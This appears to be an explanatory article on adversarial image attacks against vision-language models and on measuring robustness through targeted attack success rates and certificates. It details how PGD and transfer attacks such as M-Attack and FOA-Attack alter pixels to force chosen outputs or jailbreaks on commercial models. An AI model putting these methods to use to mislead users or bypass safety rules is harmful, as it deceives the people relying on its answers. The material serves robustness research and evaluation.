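# Targeted attack success rates and certified guarantees as measures of robustness in vision-language models

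## Misleading images and the two ways to measure resistance to them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and charts, and operate software from screenshots. As with older image-recognition networks, an attacker can alter an image's pixels so slightly that people don't notice, yet completely change the model's answer, sometimes to the exact words the attacker wanted. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they call a model robust to the extent that such alterations don't change its answers.

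There are two ways to measure robustness. One is to attack the model on many test images and measure how often the attack works. If the attacker wants a specific answer, this rate is called the targeted attack success rate. The other is to prove that no alteration smaller than a certain size can change the result. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the size it covers is the certified radius.

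### From pixels to an answer

A typical VLM has three parts. One example is LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its first part is a vision encoder, a network that cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called features. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a caption match. The second part is a projection layer, which multiplies the features Z by a matrix W. The result, H = W · Z, has the same format as the lists of numbers the language model uses to represent words. The third part is the language model, which takes in H and the user's question and produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it.

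The next version, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes larger images of 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its encoder divides each image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, which gives 576 visual tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). Each pixel has three colour values, so the model's input is 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 numbers, and an attacker may adjust every one of them.

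Newer models keep the same design but use larger components. Qwen3-VL has an image encoder of 300 or 400 million parameters and language models of 2 to 235 billion, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Some models connect the encoder to the language model differently. Llama 3.2 Vision, one of two models attacked by Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), has extra "cross-attention" layers inside the language model that use the image features as it generates text.

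*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) also uses "VLM" for models like CLIP, which produce no text and only pick the label whose text features lie closest to the image features. The term "CLIP-style model" distinguishes these from VLMs that generate text. The difference matters a great deal for certificates, because a CLIP-style model picks from a fixed list, while a VLM that generates text can answer with any sentence.

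In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) misled OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters, by altering a photograph that it had captioned "A herd of horses grazing in a field." They changed no pixel value by more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the new caption was "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." They also tried to make the model output the sentence "Please reset your password" for ordinary photographs. They succeeded on about 52% of images with the same one-step limit and on all of them with a four-step limit. They were concerned that a malicious stranger could post such a picture and mislead an honest user who asks a model about it.

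According to Fox and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2015 that such a small change can have a large effect because networks behave roughly linearly over short distances, and tiny changes to very many inputs add up. If a score inside the network were the sum of all 338,688 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1, random noise of one step (1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1) would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 2.3. An attacker who knew the signs could push every pixel one step in the harmful direction and move the score by 338,688/255, or about 1,328. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a model can withstand camera noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size per pixel.

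### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to the image. Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, which turns the changes to thousands of pixels into a single number. Two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

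A grey image of four pixels might have the values 100, 150, 200 and 50. Three possible changes to it have the following results.

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −4, 0 | 4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| +4, −4, +4, −4 | 4 | √64 = 8 |
| +8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | √64 = 8 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 4 permits the first two changes but not the third, while an ℓ2 budget of 5 permits only the first. Papers usually divide pixel values by 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4 becomes 4/255. The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

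The two norms can differ more in larger images. If every one of d values changes by ε, the ℓ∞ norm is ε and the ℓ2 norm is ε√d. For the four-pixel image, √d is 2. For LLaVA-1.5 it is about 582, so an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.28, and a budget of 4/255 up to 9.13. An ℓ∞ budget therefore allows much larger changes than an ℓ2 budget of the same numerical value.

Budgets are an imperfect proxy for whether a person would notice a change. Schlarmann and Hein picked 1/255 and 4/255 because such changes are hardly visible, while other teams at the time used 16/255 or set no limit. Neither norm measures visibility directly. For example, a person would not notice a whole photograph moving one pixel to the left, but that change can have a large norm.

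### What the attacker knows and wants

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's full architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel influences the output. Attackers normally have this access to any model whose weights are public. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) also describes gray-box access, where the attacker knows some components, such as a vision encoder that the developer took from a public source.

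An attacker without white-box access can use a transfer attack, which computes the misleading image on a model the attacker holds, the surrogate, and then submits it to the target. In 2023 Dong and colleagues did this with public vision encoders as surrogates. According to Fox and colleagues, Google's Bard described the resulting images wrongly 22% of the time and GPT-4V did so 45% of the time. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in detail, 36 assume black-box access, where the attacker cannot see the model's internals, and 16 assume white-box access.

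An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so the attacker tries to make the correct answer as improbable as possible. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose, so the attacker tries to make that text as probable as possible. Targeted attacks are much harder. Schlarmann and Hein tested both kinds on the same 100 photographs at 1/255, using ten steps of search. The untargeted attack lowered a standard score of caption quality to 38.6, compared with about 84 for the unattacked model on a larger sample. The targeted attack never produced the chosen sentence.

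### The worst-case question

For a given image x, text prompt q and budget ε, both measures concern whether any change δ with norm at most ε makes the model's result on x + δ differ from its result on x.

If no change to an image within a given budget alters the model's result, the model is robust at that image and budget. The size of the smallest change that alters the result is the image's true radius, and the model is robust at every budget below it. A classifier's result is a label, but a VLM produces text, so evaluators have to decide which differences in wording count, since two captions can differ in every word and have the same meaning.

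A model is robust in the general sense if no allowed change to the image alters its answer, whatever the attacker's access, search method or skill. Hiding a model's weights can make misleading images harder to find, but it doesn't remove them. Targeted robustness is narrower and requires only that no allowed change produces one particular answer. General robustness therefore implies targeted robustness for every target that differs from the original answer. The converse is false, because a model might never output "Please reset your password" and still call the horses a giraffe.

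Nobody can answer the question for a model like LLaVA-1.5 by trying every image. The four-pixel picture with a budget of one step has 3⁴ = 81 candidates, because each pixel can go down, stay the same or go up. With the same budget, an image for LLaVA-1.5 has up to 3 to the power of 338,688 candidates, a number with about 161,600 digits.

Cleverer exact methods, called complete verifiers, divide the allowed changes into regions and settle each region by calculation, so they always reach the right verdict if they finish. But exact verification is NP-complete according to *SoK* (2020), a systematic review of certified robustness, so no known method avoids an explosion of running time in the worst case. Unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, no fast approximate method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius either. These are worst-case results, and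 complete verifiers do finish on networks far smaller than a VLM. Size remains the bottleneck, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a yearly contest that judges verifiers on scalability and speed. VLMs are also harder to verify because each token of the answer feeds into the next, so an exact proof about a sentence would have to follow all the ways the sentence might begin to diverge.

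### Searching and proving

An attack tests a model by searching for a change to the image, within a set budget, that makes the model fail. The attacker starts from the original image and improves the change step by step, usually by following the model's own gradients. If the attack succeeds, it proves that such a change exists for that image, but if it fails, one may still exist. Schlarmann and Hein ran the same targeted attack on the same 100 photographs with a budget of 1/255 and varied only the number of search steps. The success rate was 0% after 10 steps, 12% after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000, so the 10-step search missed changes that existed for at least 83 of the images. Fox and colleagues gave their untargeted attack a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the photograph with any picture, and LLaVA-1.5 still answered 51.4% of 500 questions correctly. Some of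 those questions may be easy to guess without a picture, but the figure still reflects the limits of a 30-step search more than the model's robustness. Their results for Llama 3.2 Vision also suggest that the search was inadequate. Accuracy under attack was 32.4% at 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255, but true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

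A certificate is a proof that covers all allowed changes to the input, including those no attacker has thought of. However, a verifier may fail to prove a guarantee that is true. Many verifiers save time by tracking only a range of possible values for each quantity in the network, which loses information about how the quantities are related. Suppose a network computes a and b, both always equal to the same input between −1 and 1, and then subtracts them, so the output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the ranges of a and b must allow for any output from −2 to 2, and so cannot certify that the output stays below 1. This slack grows over many layers until the verifier can certify nothing. Randomized smoothing does scale to large networks because it doesn't track their internal values. It adds random noise to the input many times and certifies the combined result, with a small, stated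 probability of error. The certificate applies to the resulting noise-averaged model and does not cover the original model.

Suppose a researcher has both kinds of measurement for the same model, the same test images, the same budget in the same norm and the same rule for what counts as correct. Then the unknown worst-case accuracy lies between them:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

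Certified accuracy is the share of test cases with a correct answer and a proof that the answer stays correct under every change to the image within the attack budget. Accuracy under attack is the share that a given attack leaves correct. True robust accuracy lies between the two, so a narrow gap would give a close estimate of it. A wide gap could come from a weak attack, a weak proof or both. If the certificate is probabilistic, certified accuracy is a lower bound only up to the certificate's error probability.

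### From classifiers to VLMs

Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that imperceptible changes to images make image classifiers fail, and that changes computed for one network often fool another. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues published the best-known example, an altered image of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Attacks on early captioning systems followed. In 2023, as VLMs built around large language models spread, several groups, including Schlarmann and Hein and the Bard study's team, attacked them within months of one another. Another group, Bailey and colleagues, forced LLaVA to output exact strings, leak private information and break its safety rules, each in more than 80% of attempts, according to Fox and colleagues.

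Certification has progressed more slowly. Jain and colleagues find methods that certify individual encoders, including an adaptation of randomized smoothing to CLIP-style models, and a few that work through the prompt. They judge that certifying the whole chain of encoder, fusion with text and word-by-word generation "remains challenging". Their survey may miss recent progress because it focuses on attacks, does not claim to list every defence and excludes preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

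The certificate by Yang and colleagues, published after the survey, illustrates the difficulty. They compute how far the features of a gyoza image can shift toward "triangular" before a CLIP-style model changes its label to samosa. The limit is 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. They can compute it exactly because the calculation begins after the vision encoder, where the model only compares directions in space. The certificate gives no bound on how far an attacker can shift those features by changing pixels.

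## How a targeted attack is computed

A targeted attack starts with an image, a question and the answer the attacker wants. The attacker defines a number, the loss, that falls as the model comes closer to giving that answer. The attacker then searches the allowed changes to the image for the one that makes the loss smallest.

For an image x, a question q and a target text with the tokens y₁ to y_T, the attacker's problem is:

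minimise L(δ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here p is the probability the model gives each target token once the earlier target tokens are in place. If a target has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the model would write the whole target with probability 0.045, and the loss is 3.1. The second token accounts for 2.3 of that, so the search will work mostly on that token. Once the loss falls below about 0.69, the whole target has a probability above one half. Each token must then also have a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most probable token will output the target exactly.

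### One step of the search

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues established in 2017 as a test of robustness. Each step has three parts. First, the attacker computes the gradient, which tells for every pixel value how the loss would respond to a small increase. Second, the attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α, the step size, in the direction that lowers the loss. Third, the attacker cuts back any change that has left the budget (the "projection"). With an ℓ∞ budget, the whole step is:

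δ_new = clip(δ − α · sign(∇L(δ)), −ε, ε)

The four-pixel image from the previous section can illustrate one step, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Change so far | +4 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.3 | +0.02 | −5 | +0.1 |
| Change after the move | +5 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
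| Change after clipping | +4 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| New value | 104 | 148 | 201 | 51 |

The third pixel's gradient is 250 times as large as the second's, yet both move by one. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker gains most by moving them all. Under an ℓ2 budget, the pixels share one limit, so the attacker moves them in proportion to the gradient and shrinks the whole change if its norm exceeds the budget.

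PGD repeats this step tens or thousands of times, and its success depends on the step size. Long steps can jump back and forth across a narrow region of low loss, while short steps may not reach it before the attack ends. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) varied only the step size of its attack on GPT-4o and reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 71% with steps of 0.25/255, 95% with 1/255 and 97% with 2/255.

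Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, adjusts the step size during the search. It starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range, and uses momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps lowered the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. It is usually stronger than PGD with the same number of steps because it explores with long steps, refines with short ones and keeps its best result. Evaluators also don't have to tune the step size by hand, which matters because a badly tuned step size can make a fragile model look robust.

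When Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) removed only momentum from their attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, its average ASR on three commercial models fell from 60% to 38%.

### Aiming at a text or at an image's features

The loss above is computed through the whole model, from the pixels to the word probabilities. Minimizing it can make the model output an exact sentence, and Schlarmann and Hein needed this kind of objective to do that with OpenFlamingo. But the attacker needs the weights of the vision encoder, the projection layer and the language model, and the resulting image is fitted to one target text and usually to one question.

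The alternative is to pick a second image, x_tar, which shows what the attacker wants the model to see. The attacker then changes the first image until a vision encoder f gives it similar features:

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(x_tar)), subject to the same budget

The cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. This objective does not include the language model or the question. In a model like LLaVA, the language model receives the image only as projected features. Real attacks match the target's features only partially, but if an altered photograph of a dog had exactly the features of a photograph of a clock tower, the language model would receive the same input for both and answer every question about the dog as if it were about the tower.

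An attacker can therefore work with public encoders alone, which makes this objective suitable for transfer attacks on closed models. Gradients through another language model would fit the image to details that the closed model probably doesn't share. Vision encoders have more in common. Li and colleagues argue that models trained on different data still learn to pick out the main objects in a picture, so a change that adds "clock tower" to the features of several encoders may also add it to those of an unseen one. The main evidence for this hypothesis is that the attacks work, since the internals of closed models are secret.

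The attacker gives up control over the wording. In these papers, an attack succeeds when the model describes the altered image much as it describes the target image, as judged by another language model. This ASR is not comparable with Schlarmann and Hein's 83%, which counts exact matches to a target sentence.

### AttackVLM and M-Attack

AttackVLM (2023) was the first transfer attack to apply feature matching to VLMs. According to Li and colleagues, it showed that matching the features of a target image works better than matching those of a target text. It was effective against open models of the time, but Li and colleagues measured an ASR of at most 2% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. In failed attacks by AttackVLM and two later methods, they found that the changes were spread almost evenly over the image, with little recognisable structure. About a fifth of the models' answers used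 vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The models had detected something odd in the image but did not recognise the target.

Li and colleagues then built M-Attack, which differs from AttackVLM in two ways. At every step, it takes a random crop of the image, enlarges it and compares its features with those of the target. Successive crops overlap, so details of the target build up in the same central regions. M-Attack also averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders with different patch sizes, combining fine detail from small patches with overall shape from large ones.

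In one comparison of matching methods, whole-image matching reached the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on the commercial models. An attack can improve on its own objective by exploiting quirks of the surrogate that no other model shares. Random crops make this harder because the change has to work for many views of the image.

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 images at three ℓ∞ budgets.

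| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The budget matters a lot, and 16/255 is four times the larger of the two budgets that Schlarmann and Hein considered hardly visible. Claude 3.5 looks far more robust than GPT-4o, but part of the difference may be that the three surrogate encoders resembled Claude's own encoder less closely. Li and colleagues removed the surrogates one at a time and found that the ASR depended on different surrogates for different models. Without the encoder with the largest patches, it fell from 26% to 3% on Claude but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Without the encoder with the smallest patches, it fell to 66% on GPT-4o and 39% on Gemini.

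M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images against OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering. Li and colleagues suggest that this reasoning offered little protection because it happens only in text, after the vision component has misread the image.

### Finer alignment

M-Attack compares one summary list of features per crop, but the language model in a LLaVA-style VLM receives the features of the individual patches. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced FOA-Attack, which matches both the summary and the patch features, in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*. It groups the patch features of each image into a few clusters and pairs the clusters of the altered image with those of the target so that the total distance is as small as possible. The distance between two clusters is one minus their cosine similarity. If cluster A is 0.2 from target cluster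 1 and 0.9 from target cluster 2, while B is 0.8 and 0.3 from them, the best plan pairs A with 1 and B with 2 for a total of 0.5. The full method, called optimal transport, also allows a cluster to be split between several partners. The attack then reduces this total together with the mismatch between the summary features.

On 1,000 images at 16/255, FOA-Attack raised the ASR from M-Attack's 60.3% to 75.1% on GPT-4o, from 44.8% to 53.4% on Gemini 2.0 and from 6.0% to 11.9% on Claude 3.5. M-Attack's own paper reports 95% on GPT-4o. The 60.3% is lower mainly because Jia and colleagues set a stricter cut-off for the judge, and at that cut-off Li and colleagues' own run on 1,000 images gave 61.4%. The two papers agree less well on AttackVLM. With the same CLIP surrogate on GPT-4o, Li and colleagues report 2% and Jia and colleagues 39.7%. The stricter cut-off can't explain this gap, because it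 would lower Jia and colleagues' figure.

The next improvement came from M-Attack's own team. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from two successive M-Attack crops were almost perpendicular, even where the crops overlapped heavily. Each step therefore largely ignored the direction of the one before. They treat the gradient of a single crop as a direction common to all crops plus noise with variance σ². If the noise of different crops has an average correlation ρ, the variance after averaging K crops is at most

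σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

Averaging ten crops cuts the noise variance to a tenth if there is no correlation, but only to 0.28 of its original value if the correlation is 0.2, so each additional crop helps less. M-Attack-V2 averages ten crops per step and also aims at a few extra images similar to the target. In tests on 100 image pairs at 16/255, it raised the ASR from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. With two more encoders as surrogates, it reached 73%, 75% and 99%, respectively.

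FRA-Attack, by Yuan and colleagues, separates information by frequency, meaning how quickly it varies across the image. It matches the quickly varying part of the patch features, which they believe carries the details of the main object. It weakens the quickly varying part of the gradient, which they regard as mostly noise specific to the surrogate. They ran five attacks on the same commercial models, all at 16/255 and with the same judge.

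| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 51.3% | 30.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |

They used 1,000 image pairs but ran AttackVLM on only the first 100. They ran M-Attack-V2 without its extra target images because they considered the outside image collection an unfair advantage, so its results understate the full method's performance. Letting the models reason first changed FRA-Attack's results by less than three points in either direction. On Gemini 3 Flash, FRA-Attack did slightly better without its gradient filter (53.1%). On the open model Gemma 3 27B, the older M-Attack-V2 beat FRA-Attack by 30.2% to 28.0%.

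The most recent result, from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), is much higher. The paper extends FOA-Attack into IAU-FOA, which lets clusters without a good counterpart stay partly unmatched. At each step, it also averages over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, so that the change survives whatever processing a closed service applies. On GPT-5.4 its ASR was 67.2%, compared with 21.9% for M-Attack and 39.0% for the best earlier attack tested. The comparison did not include FRA-Attack. In August 2026 the team ran IAU-FOA on newer models and measured 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

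### An ASR belongs to an attack and a model

For GPT-5.4, these papers give an ASR of 0%, about 23%, 27%, 38%, 44.5% or 67%, depending on the attack, all with a budget of 16/255. Updates to the model under the same name are unlikely to explain the rise, because Yuan's team and Jia's 2026 team independently tested three of the same attacks on GPT-5.4 and their figures differ by at most 2.3 points. Changes that work against GPT-5.4 within this budget existed all along for at least 67% of the 2026 team's images, and the earlier attacks missed many of them.

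Apart from errors by the judge, an ASR is therefore only a lower bound on the share of images for which some allowed change succeeds. Running one attack for longer may not close the gap. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of steps from 300 to 500, the average ASR rose only from 60.0% to 62.3%, and they concluded that FRA-Attack had nearly converged. IAU-FOA also took 300 steps but did far better on GPT-5.4, with a different objective and two more surrogates. A different attack may still succeed on more images after one attack's ASR has levelled off.

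An attack's success rate depends as much on the attacker's resources as on the method. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three surrogates with a single CLIP encoder, FRA-Attack's ASR on GPT-5.4 fell to 6%, and none of the four attacks they tested this way exceeded 7%. The test images also affect the result. Against GPT-5.4, IAU-FOA succeeded on 81% of a set of 100 image pairs but on 67.2% of the full 1,000. The 2026 team chose the attack's settings using sets of 100 pairs, which may have inflated the result on the smaller test.

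Even the ranking of models by robustness can depend on the attack. In the August 2026 tests, M-Attack-V2 succeeded more often against Claude Opus 5 (66.9% of images) than against Gemini 3.7 Flash (55.3%), but IAU-FOA succeeded more often against Gemini (81.2%) than against Claude (75.6%).

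## How an answer is counted as a success

A VLM answers in text, so researchers must decide which answers count as successes before they can compute an attack's success rate. They choose the test images and, for a targeted attack, a target for each one. They ask the model about each altered image and pass its answer to a judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. If the judge gives a score, they set a cut-off for success. They then divide the number of successes by the number of cases, sometimes averaging over several models or datasets.

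The main test of M-Attack is typical. Li and colleagues used 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The commercial model under attack wrote one caption for each altered photograph and another for its target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The language model is given only the captions, so if the attacked model describes the target image badly, the altered photograph's caption is compared with that bad description.

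### Exact strings, keywords and similarity scores

The strictest test is an exact match between the model's output and the target text. Schlarmann and Hein used it for the target "Please reset your password", and it also suits tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as class labels. It works poorly for free descriptions, because two good captions of the same photograph rarely have the same wording.

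For descriptions, Li and colleagues introduced the keyword matching rate. Earlier papers had checked whether an answer named the target's main object, without defining what that was. Li's team wrote several keywords for each image by hand and used GPT-4o to look for each keyword, or a word of similar meaning, in the model's answer. The rate is the share of keywords found. The team counted successes at three cut-offs, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and checked 20% of the matches by hand. If the keywords are "kid", "eating" and "cake", an answer that matches two of them has a rate of 0.67 and counts as a success at the first two cut-offs but not the third.

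| Answer | Keyword matching rate | Success at 0.25 | Success at 0.5 | Success at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child sits at a table. | 1/3 | yes | no | no |
| A child sits in front of a birthday cake. | 2/3 | yes | yes | no |
| A small boy is eating cake. | 3/3 | yes | yes | yes |

The similarity judge is more lenient. Its instructions are to ignore fine details and give 0.3 to 0.5 to texts that are "related but not highly similar", so an answer that shares only a general theme with the target can pass a cut-off of 0.3. On the same 100 images, the four rules give very different results for M-Attack on GPT-4o.

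| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 95% |
| Keyword matching rate of at least 0.25 | 82% |
| Keyword matching rate of at least 0.5 | 54% |
| Keyword matching rate of 1.0 | 13% |

At least 13 of the answers passed the similarity rule even though they contained fewer than a quarter of the keywords. There is no fixed conversion between the rules, though. On Claude 3.5, the success rate was 29% under the similarity rule and 31% under the loosest keyword rule.

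Writing keywords for 1,000 images was too much work, so for a larger test Li's team varied the similarity cut-off instead. They compared M-Attack with AnyAttack, an earlier transfer attack.

| Cut-off | M-Attack, GPT-4o | AnyAttack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.4 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
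| 0.6 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

On GPT-4o, raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.4 removes four fifths of AnyAttack's successes but less than a third of M-Attack's. Most of AnyAttack's successes at 0.3 were therefore answers that only vaguely resembled the target. On Claude 3.5, the same change reverses which attack succeeds more often, although the gap between them is small enough at both cut-offs to be due to chance.

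The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, which suggests that the judge gives only a few round scores. A quarter of M-Attack's answers on GPT-4o fall between the cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.4. When scores are bunched like this, the success rate can depend heavily on whether an answer that scores exactly the cut-off passes.

### Successes without an attack

The base rate is the share of answers that count as successes when nobody attacks the model, and an attack success rate (ASR) means little without it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the base rate for a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. They generated a picture from each harmful request, changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, and gave the picture and the request to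 MiniGPT-4, an open VLM. GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Change to the picture | Judged success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| Random noise within the same limit | 46.0% |
| Alteration computed to match CLIP features directly | 18.2% |
| Full attack | 60.0% |

The full attack has an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, but only 15 points of that come from the computed change to the pixels. The rest comes from the picture and the request. Direct feature matching did worse than leaving the picture unchanged, so it seems to have made success less likely. Without the first row for comparison, direct feature matching would look like a weak attack that worked 18.2% of the time.

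The test cases can also cause a high base rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study. Models in that study complied with 31% to 52% of these requests without any jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's rules would prohibit. They found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

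For targeted attacks on captions, the base rate is how often the caption of an unaltered image already resembles the target's caption. It should be close to zero if the images are unrelated, but it may differ between models. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks, including AttackVLM and AnyAttack, on 100 image pairs with a cut-off of 0.5. None exceeded 2% on 11 of the models, but they scored between 9% and 16% on Gemma 3 27B. Something about Gemma's descriptions probably makes them look similar to the target's, since it is unlikely that four attacks that failed on those 11 models all worked on Gemma. M-Attack's 18.9% on Gemma may therefore be mostly base rate. A run on unaltered images would settle the question.

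Automatic judges also disagree with people. Li, Cao and colleagues had five volunteers judge their attack's answers by majority vote, and the volunteers counted 77.0% as successes. Two other language models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, counted 65.0% and 68.0%. If Qwen3 and the volunteers judged the same answers, they disagreed on at least 12% of them. The disagreement could be much larger, because two judges can reach the same total while accepting different answers. The team treats its GPT-based rate as an automatic measure and does not claim that it matches human judgment.

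Simple rules can be less accurate. In the same study, a dictionary judge counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the typical refusal phrases. For an older jailbreak called FigStep, tested on the open model InstructBLIP with one set of requests, the attack success rate was 68.5% with the dictionary judge and 30.5% with GPT-4 as the judge. Many answers contained neither a refusal nor useful help.

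### Wrong answers that miss the target

A targeted ASR doesn't count any wrong answer except the one the attacker chose. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) report accuracy alongside ASR in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, which shows how much a targeted ASR can leave out. They attacked LLaVA-1.5 with FOA-Attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and gave the attacker full access to the vision encoder. They tested LLaVA with its own encoder and with two replacements, FARE and TeCoA, which are CLIP encoders trained on attacked images to make them more robust. The model had to answer 100 science questions about images and sort 500 images into ten classes. An answer counted as correct if it matched the right answer and as an attack success if it matched the attacker's.

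| Task | Encoder | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual questions | LLaVA's own | 54.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Visual questions | FARE | 49.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Classification | LLaVA's own | 92.4% | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Classification | TeCoA | 88.2% | 29.0% | 20.0% |

With FARE, the ASR on visual questions is 0%, but the attack still made the model answer incorrectly 17 of the 49 questions it had answered correctly before, or slightly more if the attack also corrected some wrong answers. FARE improves on LLaVA's own encoder by 22 points in ASR but by only 10 in accuracy under attack.

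The 0% is also odd because the model gave 68 wrong answers on a task that required selecting an answer from a list. If each target had been one of the few wrong options, some of those answers should have matched their targets by chance. The result may depend partly on how the team chose the targets or read the answers.

For TeCoA, the percentages correspond to 145 correct answers, 100 answers that match the target and 255 other failures. The model answered 441 images correctly without an attack, so it lost 296 correct answers, about three times as many as the ASR counts. The ASR does reflect real control by the attacker, since errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would have matched the target on only about 8% of the images.

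ASR and the drop in accuracy can rank attacks in opposite orders. Against FARE on visual questions, M-Attack had a higher ASR than FOA-Attack (5% versus 0%) but lowered accuracy by two points, from 49% to 47%, while FOA-Attack lowered it by 17 points.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from a general sensitivity to altered images. On images with random Gaussian noise and no attack, accuracy was 38.0% for FARE on visual questions and 59.2% for TeCoA on classification. Both figures lie between the accuracy on unaltered images and the accuracy under FOA-Attack. This is only a rough control, because random noise has a different structure from an attacker's changes.

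Captions have no single correct answer, so Xia and colleagues used similarity scores to measure both accuracy and attack success. They counted a caption as correct if its similarity to the original LLaVA's caption of the unaltered image was at least 0.5, and as an attack success if its similarity to the target's caption was above 0.3. With FARE under FOA-Attack, 19% of the captions were correct and 51% were attack successes, so at least 30% were neither. Accuracy measured this way has a ceiling below 100%, since even the original LLaVA, with no attack, scored only 92% against its own captions of the same images.

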